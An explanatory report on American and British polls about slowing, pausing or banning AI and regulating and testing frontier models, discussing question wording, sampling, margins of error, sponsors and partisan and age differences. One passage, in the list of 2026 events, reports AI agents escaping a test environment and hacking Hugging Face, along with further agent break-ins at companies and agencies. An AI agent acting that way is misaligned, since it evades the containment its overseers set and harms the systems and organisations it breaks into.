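# American and British polls on slowing AI development and regulating frontier models

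## What the polls ask and how they are made

Since 2023, pollsters in the United States and Great Britain have asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) development should slow down, pause or stop, and whether governments should regulate and test the most capable systems. Large majorities often give the cautious answer. Those majorities are hard to interpret because pollsters have asked quite different questions, recruited respondents in quite different ways, and sometimes worked for organisations that want a particular policy.

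Much of the policy argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Only a handful of companies build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but would not count as one now. Journalists use the term without explaining it, as in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Most of the pollsters quoted below asked only about "AI", so respondents had to decide for themselves what the question was about. In the Los Angeles Times report, a Minnesota truck driver thinks first of self-driving trucks on the interstate, while a science teacher in Utah objects that the president lets the AI companies do as they like. Both complaints could lead to the same answer in a poll, but only the teacher's is plainly about the companies that build frontier models.

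### Five opinions under one headline

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anything done about it. In September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which the Associated Press news agency runs with NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked American adults about the pace of AI development, and 64% answered "too fast", according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, wrote of the same poll that 70% of adults under 30 "think the technology should be slowed", but an answer of "too fast" does not establish support for slowing it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 51% of Americans said AI was moving faster than they had expected, which does not even imply that they disapproved of the pace.

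People who favour a slowdown want AI development to continue at a lower pace. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported on a question that asked about this directly. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 1,001 people in July 2023, and 72% preferred slowing AI development, while 8% preferred speeding it up. Other questions are less direct. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) described a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters chose a "careful approach" that manages risks over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The headline equates this with going slow, but a careful approach is not necessarily a slower one.

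The Fox News item resembles a forced-choice question, which makes respondents pick one of two statements, often with no "unsure" option. The result in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* also resembles one, with 77% saying that companies should get AI right even if progress is slower and 23% preferring speed with mistakes. These shares add up to 100%, so they don't show how many respondents were uncertain. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reported that 16% were "not sure" when asked about pace in February 2026.

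A pause goes further than a slowdown because it halts development of more powerful systems, either for a set period or until a condition is met. A pollster who asks about a pause has many details to specify, such as who must stop, what would end the pause and whether foreign rivals would stop too. Respondents will make their own assumptions about any detail the pollster leaves out.

A ban would forbid anyone from building a given kind of AI system. The usual candidate is superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported another YouGov survey, in which 63% of voters said that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. A person can hold that view and still want every less capable kind of AI as quickly as possible. The article also calls superintelligence "artificial general intelligence",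 although many writers reserve that phrase for systems that only match humans.

Regulation means legal rules on how companies build, release or use AI models, such as a duty to pass safety tests before release. It does not necessarily slow development, since a model that passes its tests can go on sale the same day. People who support one policy may not support the other. In the July 2023 survey in which 72% preferred to slow AI development, only 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI, while 14% opposed it and nearly a third took neither side. Some people may want slower progress but have doubts about creating a new government agency.

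### Who answers

A probability panel is a standing group of survey respondents recruited at random from the whole population. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes the method for a July survey, which used the same panel as AP-NORC's September survey. NORC draws households at random from a list that covers about 97% of American households, then contacts them by post, email and telephone, and in person. About a quarter (24.9%) join the panel. NORC drew a random sample of panel members for the July survey, and 29.7% completed it. Multiplying the two rates gives a cumulative response rate of 7.4%, so most of the people NORC selects at random choose not to take part.

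Weighting corrects for some of the differences between the people who answer a poll and the population. If people under 30 make up a tenth of respondents but a fifth of all adults, the pollster gives each of them a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight a little below 1, so that the sample matches the population on age. AP-NORC weights by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Weighting doesn't help if the people who take part differ from other adults in some way that the weights leave out, such as how much they follow news about technology.

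An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up, typically through advertisements or websites that pay for completed surveys. The pollster then weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population. This method is cheaper and faster, and YouGov, which ran several of the AI polls, uses it.

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* provides the best direct comparison in hand of the two kinds of sample, though it dates from a 2021 test. Pew surveyed six samples of about 5,000 Americans each, three from probability panels and three opt-in, and checked the answers against 28 facts known from official sources. The probability panels missed by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30 the opt-in error rose to 11.2 points, which is a reason to distrust age breakdowns in opt-in AI polls. No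 official source counts the people who want AI slowed, so pollsters cannot run the same check on that question. An average error of six points could create a false trend from one year to the next, but it is far too small to turn a minority into a lead of 72 to 8.

Pew traced much of the opt-in error to "bogus respondents" who say yes to almost anything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. Sincere respondents also tend, to a lesser degree, to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* reports this tendency in true/false questions, agreement scales and estimates of probability, even when the researchers paid for correct answers. Both problems can affect agree-or-disagree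 questions about AI risk.

Fraud spoiled one prominent British poll result on churchgoing. YouGov's 2024 survey for the Bible Society reported that monthly attendance had risen from 8% to 12%. YouGov later acknowledged in *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* that the groups the survey emphasised included a number of fraudulent respondents, whom it had missed when questions first arose.

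It is less certain whether AI programs now fill in surveys. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026), a talk by an American pollster openly hostile to opt-in panels, cites Zhang and colleagues, who found signs of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of cases across several panels and in 41% on one. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that flagged fewer than 1% of some 4,800 responses from twelve companies, and about 16% from a thirteenth. The survey company Prolific paid for that study, and outsiders cannot inspect its detection tool. The rate probably differs greatly between suppliers, and readers of a published poll have little chance of finding it out.

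*Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall, 2026) argues that random recruitment no longer tells a reader much about the quality of the data. Enns and Marshall work for a firm that sells both probability and nonprobability samples, but a 7.4% response rate gives their argument some support. Pew's own test also supports them on one point, since all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points because politically engaged people are more likely to join and stay.

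### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by luck, and the margin of error measures how far luck alone is likely to take it. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, under simple random sampling and at the customary 95% confidence level, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Pollsters usually quote the margin of error for *p* = 0.5, where it is largest. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. For a simple random sample of that size, the formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,140), or about 2.1 percentage points, while Labow states a margin of 2.9 points.

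The gap comes from the design effect, which NORC defines as the variance of a result under the survey's actual design divided by the variance under simple random sampling with the same number of people. Unequal weights raise it because chance differences in who is sampled affect the result more when some respondents count more than others. The margin grows with the square root of the design effect, so the published figures imply a design effect of (2.9 / 2.12)², or about 1.9. AP-NORC's 2,140 interviews therefore carry about as much information as 1,100 from a simple random sample. This design effect is a little high but not unusual. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) gives 1.68 for its panel survey of 1,330 adults. With the margin applied, AP-NORC's 64% becomes a range from about 61% to 67%. Ranges for subgroups are wider. In AP-NORC's July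 survey, the margin was 3.7 points for the whole sample and 6.0 for Republicans.

Langer Research Associates warns in its online calculator, *MoE Machine*, that some pollsters leave the design effect out of their margins of error. Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* reports a poll of 2,527 voters by Noble Predictive Insights, with a margin of 2.0 points. Noble recruited through an opt-in panel and text messages and weighted the answers by party and several other traits. Its margin makes almost no allowance for that weighting, since simple random sampling would give 1.9 points. This makes Noble's poll look more precise than AP-NORC's, which it almost certainly is not. By contrast, CBS News gave a margin of 2.7 points for a YouGov poll of 2,064 adults that it published in May 2026, which implies a design effect of about 1.6.

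The margin of error is harder to justify for opt-in samples because its formula assumes random selection. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, lets its members publish a measure of precision for such a sample only if they define it and explain the statistical model behind it (*Items for Immediate Disclosure*, 2026).

The margin of error on either kind of panel does not cover bias from a question's wording or from who joins the panel. The overstated turnout in Pew's test came from who joined, and more interviews would not have removed it. To measure the effect of wording, pollsters run a split-sample experiment, in which they give random halves of a sample different wordings so that they can attribute a gap in the answers to the wording. YouGov ran one in Britain, with three groups, about leaving the European Convention on Human Rights.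 A leading question in favour of leaving shifted support by 18 points from the neutral version, several times any margin of error quoted above.

### Who pays

News organisations such as the Associated Press, CBS News and Fox News commission polls because the results make stories. Research centres such as Pew and Annenberg publish surveys as part of their ordinary work. Safety campaigns want to show that the public shares their worry. They include the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution and commissioned both YouGov surveys on slowing AI and preventing superintelligence. Industry groups, meaning AI companies and their trade associations, have the opposite interest and can also commission polls. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) is an overview of research mainly from North America and Europe, drawing on reports from companies and think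 tanks as well as academic work. It warns that results depend heavily on how researchers frame the question.

A sponsor with a cause can help its case without cheating, by choosing the questions and their order and by leaving disappointing results unpublished. It can also choose which outlet reports the results first. The AI Policy Institute gave its July 2023 results exclusively to Axios and the superintelligence results exclusively to Vox. The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report* quotes a critic who urged journalists to consult serious researchers when an advocacy group's findings "sound too good to be true". A percentage is hard to trust if the questionnaire can't be found. AAPOR's rules are the practical safeguard, because they require pollsters to name the sponsor and the original source of the money, and to publish the exact wording along with any earlier material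 likely to have influenced the answers.

### Salience, permission and the events behind the questions

Salience is how much an issue matters to people relative to other issues, whichever side they take. One way to measure it is to make people choose a single issue. In Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,004 likely voters had to name the biggest issue facing the country.

A company has public permission, or a social licence to operate, when the people affected by an activity accept that the company may carry it on. This permission is informal, so anyone who says that AI developers have or lack it must infer this from evidence such as polls.

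Pollsters often write their questions in response to the news. That makes it hard to tell how far an event changed opinion, because a new question has no earlier reading to compare with, and Dreksler and colleagues name the lack of good tracking studies as a gap in the field. Four developments lie behind many of the polls in the following sections:

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
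- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. YouGov put the same sentence to American voters that July and 70% agreed, according to Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.
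- Summer 2026: OpenAI acknowledged in July that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pointer mentions further break-ins by agents from major technology firms, at private companies, research institutions and government agencies.
- September 2026: Leaders of companies that build frontier models called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, as the Los Angeles Times reported. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. AP-NORC began its interviews twelve days later.

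## American polls on slowing, pausing or stopping AI

In a YouGov poll dated 3 April 2023, within weeks of the Future of Life Institute's open letter, almost 70% of Americans endorsed "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", according to Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023). The letter's proposed pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, but respondents could take "some kinds" to mean whichever kinds they disliked, so the figure probably overstates support for that proposal.

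The AI Policy Institute's poll followed in July. In it, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development, 8% preferred to speed it up, and a fifth chose neither. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that some 47% of the people YouGov interviewed sided with Joe Biden and 42% with Donald Trump, and that 7% were Hispanic. Hispanic Americans make up about 17% of adults, so the sample underrepresented them, though not by enough to put so large a lead in doubt. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that the results appeared to show elite and popular opinion diverging.

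Later pollsters have instead mostly asked whether AI is moving too fast, whether slowing or pausing it would be good, and whether care matters more than speed. A few have asked about banning AI smarter than humans.

### Is AI moving too fast?

Pollsters asked Americans to rate the pace of AI in at least four national surveys in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers the largest, with 5,119 adults from its probability panel. YouGov asked twice for The Economist, publishing the first result in May (YouGov, 2026) and the second about three weeks later (YouGov, 2026). Weimer's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (2026) puts the second sample at 1,604 adult citizens. AP-NORC's September poll, which Labow reported, came last. The final column of the table shows "too fast" as a share of people who gave a view.

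| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The share answering "too fast" almost certainly didn't fall between YouGov's two polls, although the second result, three weeks later, is six points lower. The three answers in the early May poll add up to 100%, with no one recorded as unsure, while 12% of the later sample gave none of the three. Among people who gave one of them, the "too fast" share rose slightly. YouGov describes the two questions only as similar.

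Reports of the AP-NORC poll differ on how many people think the pace is about right. Labow wrote that a quarter do, while the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times gives 27%. Labow was probably rounding. The 27% figure also fits with the other two shares, bringing the total to 99%.

AP-NORC's result still differs most from the others. Its 8% for "too slow" is at least four times the share in any other poll, and its "too fast" share is the lowest when only people who gave a view are counted. Unsure people may choose "about right" when a poll doesn't make it easy to answer "don't know", which could explain AP-NORC's larger middle group but hardly explains its larger "too slow" share. AP-NORC asked about AI technology in the United States, which may have made respondents think of foreign competitors, though nobody seems to have tested this.

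### Would a slowdown or a pause be good?

In a four-day online poll for the news agency Reuters that ended on 20 September 2026, Ipsos asked 1,277 adults directly about a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Even amid heavy news coverage, eight days after Dario Amodei's essay, the remaining 32% were unsure or did not answer. Most respondents (69%) said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

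Ipsos had recorded a higher figure in March 2026, when 66% agreed that the development of AI needs to slow down. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants strict rules for AI companies, includes the result in its digest *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). In the same survey, 76% felt that people need to keep up with the advancement of AI. If Ipsos asked respondents whether they agreed with each statement, people's tendency to agree with statements put to them may have raised both figures.

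YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September and let them choose between slowing AI and stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the public preferred to slow AI down and that very few wanted to stop it completely. Most respondents also thought that the United States needs to develop AI to be competitive and must do so faster than China. Someone can consistently want both a slowdown and an American lead, for instance by expecting China to slow down too or by thinking that America is far enough ahead to slow down and keep its lead. But politicians who want to race China and politicians who want to slow AI down could both cite this poll as evidence of public support.

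The polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September. Respondents were asked to choose between pausing further development to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, and continuing it for the sake of significant benefits. Across the six countries, 45.1% to 50.8% favoured pausing and 30.6% to 39.8% favoured continuing, according to the Ukrainian news site Irtafax (2026). The Romanian news site Digi24 reports that support for a pause was lowest in Germany and highest in the United Kingdom.

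Support for a pause in the United States therefore lies between 45% and 51%, at most a very slim majority, and exceeds support for continuing by between 5 and 20 points. The highest figure Digi24 reports anywhere is 51%, so its numbers do not support its opening claim that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want a pause.

The Future of Life Institute found much higher support in its October 2025 survey, in which 64% of adults wanted an "immediate pause" on developing advanced AI until the technology is proven safe, according to Public Citizen. The institute has an obvious interest in the result. It also included a condition for ending the pause in its question, while Public First reminded respondents of the benefits they would give up.

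### Careful or fast?

The largest majorities come from questions that ask people to choose between care and speed. Harris asked one for Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), Fox News asked one in the poll that Balara reported, and Ipsos asked one in its September poll for Reuters. *Trump and AI* (2026), one page of results from an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, has the shortest version, which offers only the words "safety" and "innovation" as choices.

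| Poll | Cautious option | Rival option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios and Harris, 2025 | Create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs come later | Develop AI quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even at the price of mistakes | 77% to 23% |
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | A careful approach that manages potential risks | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
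| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September 2026 | Safety | Innovation | 76% to 12%, with 11% not sure |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September 2026 | Make sure AI is developed safely and responsibly | Stay ahead of the rest of the world on AI | 73% to 23% |

These results are good evidence that Americans put safety first, but weaker evidence that they want a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% chose safety and 55% called a slowdown good, so at least 18% of respondents chose safety without endorsing a slowdown. Presumably some of them think companies can make AI safe at the current pace, and others had no opinion on the pace.

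Opt-in panels do not explain the size of these majorities. Fox News drew its 1,001 registered voters at random from a national voter file, and about three quarters of them spoke to a live interviewer. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly ran the survey. By contrast, *Trump and AI* has a margin of error of 4 points and lists no sponsor, so its 76% would deserve little weight if the other polls had not also found majorities on the same side.

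Americans also rate caution above competition when they aren't asked to choose between them. AP-NORC asked separately about several goals for the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Many people therefore consider both control and innovation highly important, which a forced choice between the two would hide.

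### Superintelligence and bans

Fewer pollsters have asked whether anyone should be allowed to build AI that is smarter than humans. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 survey, 63% of voters wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute asked about "expert-level AI" in 2025. Public Citizen reports that 57% of adults rejected its development under current conditions, including 17% who said it should never be developed and 40% who wanted a halt until it is proven controllable and safe. Calling all of them opponents would obscure the fact that most wanted to wait for proof, not ban it permanently. Just 5% of adults wanted AI developed as quickly as possible.

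The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to digital minds, ran the most detailed survey on bans, called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The institute recruited them through several commercial online panels, with targets to match the census on age, gender, region, race, education and income. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so 4 is the midpoint.

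Support averaged 4.88 for public campaigns to slow down AI development and 4.90 for government regulation that slows it down. Support for bans was slightly lower, averaging 4.82 for a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AIs, 4.66 for a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, and 4.64 for a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems. These averages indicate mild support. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 2 points for each ban, so many respondents must have disagreed.

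The AIMS questionnaire allows a rough check for acquiescence, because respondents rated both a statement supporting regulation that slows AI down and a statement opposing it. On a scale from 1 to 7, perfectly consistent answers to a statement and its opposite add up to 8. The averages were 4.90 for support and 3.40 for opposition, which add up to 8.30. If acquiescence raised both by the same amount, it raised each by 0.15, and the corrected average for support is 4.75. The ban statements had no reversed versions, but subtracting 0.15 from their averages would leave all of them at about 4.5 or higher.

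Bullock and colleagues then used regression to see who supported these policies. Background traits such as age, gender, income and politics, together with exposure to AI, explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust in governments, AI companies and AI systems raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk was associated with an increase of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing AI and 0.59 in support for bans. They measured everything at the same time, so their data cannot show that perceived risk causes support for bans. People who dislike AI for some other reason might agree both that it is risky and that governments should ban it.

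With the other kinds of trust held constant, people who trusted governments more were more supportive of slowing AI (0.23 standard deviations), while people who trusted AI companies more were less supportive (−0.27). But trust in governments by itself had almost no correlation with support for slowing (−0.05), because people who trust governments tend to trust AI companies too. The government measure also depends heavily on whether people think governments *can* regulate AI. Perhaps the safest reading is that people who distrust AI companies are more likely to want government to slow them down if they think government can do it.

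Support for bans does not seem to depend on a belief that AI will kill everyone. AIMS respondents leaned toward disagreeing that AI is likely to cause human extinction (3.86), but agreed that robots and AIs may harm future generations (5.07). In 2026, YouGov tested the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, without telling respondents whose claim it was. 22% agreed and 50% disagreed.

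People can worry about AI causing human extinction without thinking it certain. In an October 2026 Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. More saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) and of many jobs disappearing (65%). People who support a slowdown or a ban may well have these dangers in mind.

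### Party

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say AI is developing too fast, but the gap varies widely between polls. In early May 2026, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said so, a gap of 9 points. YouGov found a 5-point gap three weeks later. AP-NORC's September poll found a 22-point gap, 76% to 54%. The Democratic figure was nearly the same as in early May, but the Republican figure was 14 points lower.

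One explanation is that Republicans followed their president. The Pulse of NH notes that Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and he publicly opposed a slowdown in the weeks before AP-NORC's interviews. The two pollsters used different panels and somewhat different questions, so comparing their results can't show whether this explanation is right. CBS News reported that views in its poll, taken a week before AP-NORC's, did not closely follow age or partisanship.

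The partisan gap seems newer than the support for slowing AI. Bullock and colleagues found no effect of political orientation on support for a slowdown in 2023, and conservatives were slightly more favourable to bans. In a July 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, cited by Public Citizen, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over getting extremely powerful AI first. Part of the change seems to have happened on the left. In Fox News polls, the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by 13 points among liberals and 10 among Democrats between late 2023 and late 2025, compared with 7 among all voters, according to Balara.

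Most Republican voters favor caution on AI. A majority still told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, and 73% of Republicans in *Trump and AI* put safety first, only 7 points behind Democrats. Their support is weakest for a pause. Public First found that 44% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted to pause advanced AI development and 40% wanted to continue. Digi24 reports that almost half of these Trump voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if staying ahead means taking risks.

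That four-point lead among Trump voters is too small to count as a preference. For two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same sample, the margin of error on the lead is

margin = 1.96 × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²) / *n*)

With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error on the gap between 44% and 40% would be 4.0 points. Trump voters were only part of the American sample, so the margin of error for them was larger, and the result is effectively a tie.

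### Age and gender

The polls conflict on whether younger or older adults are more likely to say that AI is developing too fast. In AP-NORC's September survey, 70% of adults under 30 said so, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over, according to Pointer. YouGov found the opposite in May, with 64% of adults under 30 and 79% of those aged 65 and over.

Whether younger or older people are more wary of AI varies with how pollsters recruit. Fox News, which samples from a voter file, found voters under 30 more likely than those over 65 to favour the careful approach. Younger people were also gloomier in two other surveys of randomly recruited people, which asked about AI's effect on society. Pew Research Center found that 48% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In the ABC News poll, 65% of adults under 30 and 53% of those aged 40 and over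 called AI bad for society. But older people were more in favour of slowing AI in the AIMS survey, which used commercial panels, and more cautious in the Harris poll. According to Axios, 91% of baby boomers in the Harris poll favoured the slower option, compared with 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z.

Careless answers could have lowered YouGov's "too fast" figure for people under 30 by at most about three points, from about 67% to 64%, and even 67% is far below the figure for older people. People who click at random would pick "too slow" about as often as each of the other two answers, and only about 3% of respondents under 30 picked it, so at most 9% can have been clicking at random. A likelier cause is that young people who sign up for online surveys are more comfortable with technology than others their age. The random samples deserve more trust on this point because opt-in panels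 did poorly among young adults in Pew's test.

Results by gender are more consistent across polls. Women were more supportive than men of slowing AI and of bans in the AIMS survey, and more likely to choose the careful approach in the Fox News poll.

### Did support rise in 2026?

None of these pollsters had asked its question on slowing, pausing or banning AI in the same words in an earlier year, so comparing totals from different years is risky. The questions changed so much that the fall in the totals, from about 70% for a pause in April 2023 to 64% in October 2025 and at most 51% in September 2026, is very weak evidence of a change in opinion. There is also no evidence here that the public came to favour a slowdown in 2026, since large majorities already favoured one in 2023, long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

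The question about the pace of AI development is the best test of whether the events of summer 2026 changed public opinion, because pollsters asked it before and after them. Pew found 63% answering "too fast" in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September, after the break-ins and after the heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown. The different wording and the missing "not sure" answers could mask a small rise, but probably not a large one.

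General feeling about AI has become more negative. In YouGov's polling, negative views rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). In Fox News' polling, worry about AI rose 7 points in two years, to 63%. Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March 2026 whether AI has a negative effect on society. The share saying it does rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far, according to The Straits Times. The September poll has a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was the same, the margin on the change is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the monthly rise could easily be chance.

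Concern may also have grown more intense among people who already wanted AI to slow down. Someone who answered "too fast" in February had no stronger answer to give in September, even if they had become more alarmed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September that did ask how serious people thought the risks of AI were. In that poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

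## American polls on regulation and safety testing

Americans agree more about regulating AI than about pausing it. At most a slim majority favoured a pause in Public First's September 2026 poll, while about two thirds or more wanted more regulation in three other national polls that year. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of the 1,397 adults it polled by telephone in March thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, while 13% thought it was and 13% had no opinion. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% of adults said in June and July that the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount, and 8% said too much. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that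 66% wanted more regulation in October and 12% wanted less. Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports that a majority also wanted more regulation in a University of Southern California survey.

Republican support for more regulation was similar in all four polls, at 59% in Quinnipiac's, 58% in Annenberg's, 61% in Navigator's, and 61% in an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll about stricter regulation. Democratic support varied more, from 74% in Navigator's poll to 80% in the Annenberg and Reuters/Ipsos polls and 88% in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac and Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done so far, which gave Democrats a chance to criticise the Trump administration. That probably explains some of the difference, though it fits the Reuters/Ipsos figure less well.

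Some people who like AI also want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* breaks down the results of a survey from February and March 2026. Among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% said the government had done too little, compared with 83% of people who expected a very negative effect.

Demand for regulation may have risen slightly. Quinnipiac's 74% was up from 69% in April 2025, Navigator's 66% was up six points from December 2025, and Annenberg's 68% was up from 65% in the spring. Annenberg has the best data on change because 1,241 people answered both of its surveys. Among them, the share saying "too little" rose by 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 7.1. The interval barely includes zero, so the whole rise could be due to chance. But all three pollsters recorded an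 increase, which makes a small real one likely. Only Navigator's comparison extends into the autumn, after AI agents had hacked Hugging Face.

### When regulation has a cost

Quinnipiac and Annenberg did not mention any downside of regulation, such as slower progress or higher prices. Gallup mentioned slower development in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competition in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Another 9% preferred to develop capabilities as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing those rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

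This is good evidence that most Americans would accept somewhat slower progress in exchange for rules, but the wording probably increased support. Gallup asked about *maintaining* rules, so anyone who chose speed had to favour removing protections. It also combined AI safety with data security, which matters to people who have never thought about frontier models. Vigers and Lall note that Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep.

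*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a May 2026 Fox News poll in which 80% of voters gave priority to protecting public interests and 19% to promoting innovation. Although the question posed a trade-off, few people would vote against the public interest, and the wording did not specify how much innovation they would lose. In the same poll, 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict rules, found that nearly three quarters of adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. That wording at least made the slower pace explicit.

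*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, gives the fullest account of the drawbacks of regulation and includes the whole questionnaire. The program surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels in the summer of 2025. Respondents read about a proposal to require tests of any new AI program that will make decisions with significant effects on people, such as who gets a loan or a job. They then rated five arguments for the proposal and five against. The objections included claims that companies would pass the costs on to consumers, that caution would hurt innovation, and that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests.

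Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each objection convincing, and between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing. In the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it, with slightly more support among Republicans (84%) than Democrats (81%). Asked to rate the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% gave it more than 5, so at least 9% of respondents favoured the tests but did not rate them above "just tolerable".

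### Testing before release

Before a frontier model is released, testers check, for example, whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has asked about this testing in the most detail. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) covers an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Several questions gave an argument from supporters and one from opponents, including a question about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI systems for security risks. CAISI exists only by executive action, so a future administration could abolish it.

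| Proposal in AIPI's poll | Cost stated in the question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests of the most advanced models before release | Government influence over companies, slower AI development | 59% | 23% |
| A formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, government control | 65% | 19% |
| A bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release | Slower innovation, government control | 71% | 13% |
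| A permanent legal basis for CAISI | Bureaucracy, government influence over the industry | 64% | 17% |
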